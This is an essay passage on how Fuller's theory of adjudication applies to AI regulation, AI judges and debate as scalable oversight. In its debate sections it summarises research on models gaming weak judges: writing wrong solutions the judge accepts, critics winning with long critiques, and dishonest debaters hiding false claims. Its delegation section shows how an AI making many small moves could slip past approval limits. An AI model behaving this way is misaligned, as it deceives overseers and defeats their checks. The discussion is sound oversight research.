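Congress is considering managerial direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft, the SAFE AI Act, as the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The draft would let CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop models. CAISI could then consider all the companies it regulates as a group and change their limits as it learned more. Hashim and colleagues see delay as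 the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The choice of limit would affect what courts could do afterwards. If CAISI capped the computing power a company may use to train a model, a judge could determine whether the company had exceeded it. A cap on growth in capabilities would cause more disputes, because a model may improve a lot on one test and hardly at all on another.

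Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An agency can use a published test to decide whether one model is safe enough to release. But if it considers only one application at a time, it may let the industry as a whole go too fast even though every model it approves passes the test.

Competitors could also negotiate. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, that this could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

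In an antitrust case, a court has to decide whether competitors made an agreement that unlawfully restrained trade. If AI companies agreed to slow development, the court would not have to decide how fast they should go, and it could refuse to consider the argument that slowing down was safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competition over fees would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts would probably reject the AI companies' safety argument too, unless Congress had authorised the agreement or an agency had ordered it.

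### Chips and hacking tools

Judging export licences for computer chips one at a time can be misleading, as it can with court orders for medicines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, whether Tencent should get 150,000 chips depends on how many the other buyers are getting.

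Lau and colleagues also report that in November the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on a list of firms facing trade restrictions. Whether Megaspeed helped supply the chips is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on how many chips other buyers should have, so the company could usefully argue it before a tribunal.

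Within a country, companies mostly get computing power by paying for it, which settles the allocation without a hearing but leaves out universities and hospitals that can't afford it. A government that wants to help them can reserve a share of computing power and publish the conditions for using it, much as the FCC reserved some licences for small businesses.

Access to hacking tools is harder to sell. A developer may keep a model's strongest hacking abilities from the public but let selected defenders use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Suppose the developer can safely supervise ten users. If it admits a company whose software runs in 500 hospitals, each of those hospitals needs its own access less. Every extra user also increases the chance that somebody steals the tool, which endangers everyone. A rejected hospital can fairly complain that the developer ignored its published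 criteria, but it can't fairly claim that it deserved a place regardless of what happened to the other applicants.

### Expert tribunals

Some reformers want new bodies to make decisions about AI. The reformers discussed here do not use Fuller's distinction, but one can apply it to their proposals by asking what each body would have to decide.

*Law at the speed of innovation* (Dominguez Braswell, 2025), by a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggests specialist AI tribunals because ordinary courts are slow and their judges are generalists. She offers several possible models without committing to any.

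One is the commission that hears employers' challenges to citations from American workplace safety inspectors. Its judges do not write or enforce the safety rules. An AI tribunal could work this way if a legislature or an agency had written rules for developers. But she also hopes that a tribunal could settle issues as they arose, so that legislators would not have to anticipate every problem. Expert judges would understand the models better, as a labour arbitrator can come to understand an industrial process, but their expertise would not bring the other developers and users affected by a new rule into the hearing.

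Another option is a tribunal that hears private disputes when both parties agree to submit them. It would suit a hospital and a developer who disagree about whether a diagnostic model met the accuracy promised in their contract. It would be less suitable for deciding how cautious the model should be, because that decision also affects the hospital's patients, who would not have agreed to use the tribunal.

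She also suggests that ordinary courts could send technical questions to a tribunal for a non-binding answer. A court hearing the parents' lawsuit might ask whether the separate safety program would have detected the danger in the boy's messages. This is probably her most useful suggestion for design cases. The parties would need a chance to see and challenge the answer, because otherwise the judge would in effect be consulting experts in private.

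### Registers and private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks debate about AI has focused too much on which rules to make and too little on the institutions that make and apply them. In one of her proposals, developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. Commercial customers would have to check a model's registration before using it, or face a penalty.

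A hearing can settle whether a developer registered or failed to report a test it had run. Suspension is more difficult. Hadfield wants the government to be able to halt a model quickly by suspending its registration, for example when one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not tested for. The government might then have to suspend several models at once, including some that hospitals and other users depend on. An official can do this, but Hadfield does not say how much risk would justify it. Confidentiality could also prevent the other developers from seeing the disclosure they have to answer. A statute could address both problems by listing the grounds for suspension and giving each developer a prompt hearing with access to the relevant evidence.

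She also proposes registering AI agents, systems that can carry out a general instruction by themselves, for example by signing contracts and hiring people. If an agent orders goods and does not pay, the supplier has a good claim but may not know whom to sue. A register that linked the agent to a person or company would let the supplier bring the claim, though it would not decide it.

Her proposal for regulatory markets, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, goes further. The government would set the results it wants, for example that AI models must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon. It would license several private regulators to work out technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Each developer would have to hire one of them, and the government could suspend the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the results.

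This division of work is sensible by Fuller's test. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable. A private regulator could revise its requirements together, as a manager can. A tribunal could decide whether that regulator had met the conditions of its licence.

But limits set for each developer do not by themselves control the total risk. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1 per cent chance per year that its models will contribute to a disaster. If ten developers are each exactly at the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the government would have to divide that risk among the developers, which is another allocation decision.

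The government also has to be able to measure results. This is easier for self-driving cars, since accidents are common enough to count, than for biological weapons, where years without an attack might reflect good regulation or luck. Hadfield admits that the model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. Developers might look for lenient regulators, but she argues that the threat of losing their licence, and with it all their customers, would deter regulators from being lenient. That threat will work only if the government can detect leniency before a disaster.

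### Outside auditors

Illinois has chosen a more modest approach. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits of whether large developers comply with it. The annual audits begin in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. If a developer's framework promises a test before every release, the auditor can look for the test results. Whether the developer ran the tests is the sort of question a court can answer, and the auditor's report could later be used as evidence.

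Unlike an adjudicator, however, an auditor does not guarantee affected people, such as a neighbour of the data centre or a customer worried about the model, a chance to present evidence, and the developer normally pays for the audit. An audit also finds only departures from a standard, so an honest auditor can report full compliance even if the developer has promised too little. An auditor asked to decide how much safety testing is enough, and what the company should give up to pay for it, would be making management decisions.

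The White House accord has a similar difficulty. Crowell & Moring lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the companies and the government set on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. For up to a month, an auditor may have controls to inspect but no agreed minimum to judge them by. After that, the standards will be the companies' own, and because the accord is voluntary, nobody outside a company can demand a hearing if it fails to meet them.

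## Whether an AI judge could settle what a human judge cannot

Fuller offers two explanations of why courts should not set every price or divide the Timken paintings. For prices, he stresses how many repercussions a court would have to take into account, which a more capable judge might manage. For the paintings, he stresses that the museums would have "no clear issue" to argue, which seems to be a problem with the form of the proceeding. The difference hardly mattered while every judge was human, because no human could compare a million ways to divide the paintings, but a computer can.

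### Capacity or form

The capacity argument for an AI judge has three steps:

1. A hearing cannot settle an allocation with interacting outcomes because the judge cannot compare enough arrangements.
2. A computer can compare enough of them.
3. So a hearing before a computer can settle the allocation.

The form argument against it also has three:

1. Adjudication requires a definite issue for the parties to argue.
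2. Faster searching by the judge does not give them one.
3. So a computer that finds a good allocation this way has not adjudicated.

The museum example at first supports the capacity argument. A computer that assesses a million divisions a second could check every division of twenty paintings in about a second. With sixty paintings it would need about 36,500 years, so it would have to take shortcuts, as the software that repacked American television stations did.

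But the computer also needs the value of each set of paintings to each museum. Twenty paintings make more than a million possible sets, too many for any curator to value, so the computer would have to estimate most of the values from a formula. It also needs a definition of "equal shares", and searching would not show which one Mrs Timken intended. So the first step of the capacity argument is at best incomplete.

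The form argument does better. If the computer assigns the Renoir to the Metropolitan and the Cézanne and the Bellows to the Gallery, the Metropolitan's lawyer may suspect a mistake, but he has no specific finding to challenge. The computer has divided the paintings as a director running both museums would. Fuller thought managerial direction suited such tasks, so the form argument gives the museums no reason to avoid the computer. They could agree to accept whatever allocation it produces, but under the form argument that allocation would not have the authority of a judgment.

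Some people think this loss matters even if the result is good. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage in which Plato compares a doctor who persuades his patients with one who simply prescribes. Plato's speakers prefer the first doctor, partly because the second makes his patients hostile.

### Claims that machines already help to decide

Software already helps decide simple claims. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an English online service for money claims. If a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need only documents. It summarises each side's case for the parties to confirm, then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator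 reviews and issues. Fuller recommended that human arbitrators check their own summaries with the parties in the same way.

These disputes would suit a human judge too, so they don't test the capacity argument. Meliniotis thinks a fully autonomous system could not adjudicate even these, however accurate it became, because a person must take responsibility for the decision and answer for it. He also worries that a human arbitrator who starts from an AI summary has already let the system choose what matters. His objection would apply to the claim for a week's vacation as much as to the paintings, so it is separate from Fuller's limit. Fuller's definition starts from what the litigant may do, and it might include a machine that reliably responded to proofs. Meliniotis, who also draws on Fuller, would answer that a machine only simulates a response.

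In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) finds a closer similarity between judges and AI models. A judge extends the pattern of past cases to a new one and turns to principles when several extensions fit. A language model extends patterns in its training data, and its developers try to give it principles to follow when the most likely answer would be harmful. Caputo discusses Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against a written list of principles, and case-based reasoning, in which the model works by analogy from a collection of decided examples.

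Both methods could help where a standard is loose. A model that had studied thousands of dismissals might apply "just cause" more consistently than most arbitrators. They offer less help with interaction. A principle such as "each museum should fill the gaps in its collection" favours many divisions of the paintings, and a precedent about one collection says little about another with different pictures. (Caputo does not discuss allocation, so this application is an inference.)

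AI judges may also change which questions people want judges to answer. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI judges to encourage "codified justice" at the expense of discretionary moral judgment. If so, a court with an AI judge might more readily interpret "equal shares" as equal sale prices, because software can easily apply that test.

### A system that answers every objection

Besides announcing a division, an AI system could quickly answer the museums' objections to it. Suppose the Metropolitan is offered only the Renoir and asks for the Bellows too. With the values in the earlier example, the system can reply that this would add 2 to the Metropolitan's share and take 3 from the Gallery's. The Metropolitan may answer that the Gallery has exaggerated the painting's value to it. The system can then work out that the Bellows should go to the Metropolitan only if it is worth less than 2 to the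 Gallery.

That is a definite issue. The Gallery can show what gap the Bellows would fill, the Metropolitan can point to similar pictures the Gallery already owns, and the answer can change the result. The museums could also challenge the whole division by naming a better one. In both cases, the system would meet the duties Eisenberg placed on judges by responding to the parties' arguments and changing its decision when they were right.

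This possibility weakens the form argument. Faster searching alone gives the parties nothing to argue about, but a system that works out which disputed facts would change the result can give them an issue. The museums would still need to agree on a standard or have someone set it for them. With twenty paintings, correcting one figure might change which museum gets several of them, so the other museum would need a chance to answer the new division. The curators would need time to prepare their evidence, even though the computer can recalculate in seconds.

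Prices would be harder to settle. The system could predict whom each possible aluminium price would affect and invite the sawmills to respond before the court chose one. But thousands of businesses would object, and each successful objection could change the prices the others had to respond to.

The museums would also have to trust the system's replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a person check one model's claims in rounds. The result becomes less reliable the more often a check passes a false claim or the person carries out a check wrongly. The paper compares this to "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In earlier experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when they heard two models argue for opposing answers.

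### Two models before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Training models to win these debates should reward honesty if lies are easier to expose than to defend.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. They chose scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each person, acting as a judge, chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about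 the subject. They also tested consultancy, groups of judges, and AI models as judges.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single consultant | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

People who read a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, but they started below the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing would give and were still wrong about four times in ten after reading it. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

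Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones.

Debate can also be useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a second copy of the model criticising each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent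 of the gap in peak accuracy. But the critic at first learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a complicated objection.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the puzzles had answers that a computer could verify. The researchers did not test vaguer questions, which would include most of those that reach a court.

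*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another method, which resembles mediation. The models resolve their own disagreement, and the judge checks the result. Like an arbitrator who signs terms both sides have already agreed to, the judge may miss a mistake that neither side has a reason to mention.

### Questions that break into checkable steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how debate can make a hard question easy to judge. One model writes a large piece of software, and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two models argue about one step of that function, then about how a code library behaves, and finally about which version of the library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the software.

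The method fails if a dishonest model breaks its case into so many difficult claims that nobody can find the false one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the honest opponent can then only guess where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by accepting only arguments that would survive small errors in their parts.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this condition with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose a model labels two-thirds of the papers as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly labelled as supporting it. An opponent who checks one of the papers labelled as supporting, chosen at random, therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a wrong label, and ten picks raise that to about 94 per cent. But if the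 model labels 50 of 99 papers as supporting, one wrong label could change the answer, and the opponent may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive. They also prove that no debate procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgments only as answers to questions, with no further structure to exploit.

This sensitivity to small errors is different from interaction, although it resembles Fuller's limit in being a difficulty in the task that a better procedure cannot remove. (The comparison with Fuller, here and below, is an inference.) Whether one paper supports the claim does not depend on whether another does, so the 99 papers can be judged separately, even though a small error could change the majority. Conversely, the two portraits that were worth far more as a pair interact strongly, but a small error in their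 values would not change the conclusion that they belong together.

Debate can also work in theory when there are many possible answers. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a human judge could in principle certify answers to a very large class of problems, including finding the best division of a collection, if the debate has enough rounds. If one model claims that no division has a higher total value than its own, the other only has to name one that does, and the judge compares the two. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate to decide it correctly.

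When many divisions are nearly as good as the best, a slight error in one painting's value could again change which one ranks first. The models could instead argue about whether a division is within 5 per cent of the best. Small errors would change that answer less often, and a division that close to the best would probably be good enough for the museums.

Debate and adjudication therefore both need an issue small enough for a judge to decide, but debate can reach such an issue in some tasks where outcomes interact. Debate still assumes that the question has a correct answer, so it can't supply a missing meaning for "equal shares". The debaters are also models competing for a reward, whereas adjudication, as Fuller defines it, guarantees participation to the parties a decision affects. A debate about the paintings would come closer to adjudication if each museum directed one of the models.

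A debate can also end without an answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that a procedure that returns no answer when an argument is too sensitive avoids false answers, but is of little use if it often returns none. A court can likewise dismiss an unproved claim. That works for a claim for damages, but if the court dismissed the museums' claims, they would still have to divide the collection.

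### Delegating the allocation

An AI system that allocates as a manager needs the safeguards that suit managers. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for these safeguards in American administrative law, which lets legislatures and courts control agencies that know more than they do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency must consult the public before it makes rules, and courts can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar conditions for AI systems, and thinks people might keep some decisions, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept.

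Some of Caputo's examples are allocations. An AI company has a limited number of people who test its models by attacking them, and an AI system might decide which risks they work on. Caputo would require the system to explain its choices and get human approval for very large changes. These conditions resemble Eisenberg's consultative process, in which officials must listen but may base their decision on other things too. They don't require the testers or the public to have a definite issue to argue, so they can work where a hearing would not.

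Requiring approval only for large changes could still miss the total effect of small ones. Suppose a company has 100 testers and requires approval to move more than ten at once. A system that moves three a week from biological risks to cyberattacks will have moved thirty after ten weeks without approval. The company could prevent this by applying the limit to the total moved since the last approval. Reviewers also need to know whether the system's stated reasons are its real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for examining how models work will eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

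Caputo's other example is computing power, which AI companies already divide among users through prices and through software that sets how much each request gets. He expects that access may become important enough for users to need enforceable rights to it. If a law guaranteed everyone a fixed minimum, a user who received less would have a claim of entitlement, and a judge could decide it from the usage records. The software could still divide the computing power that remained after everyone had received the minimum.
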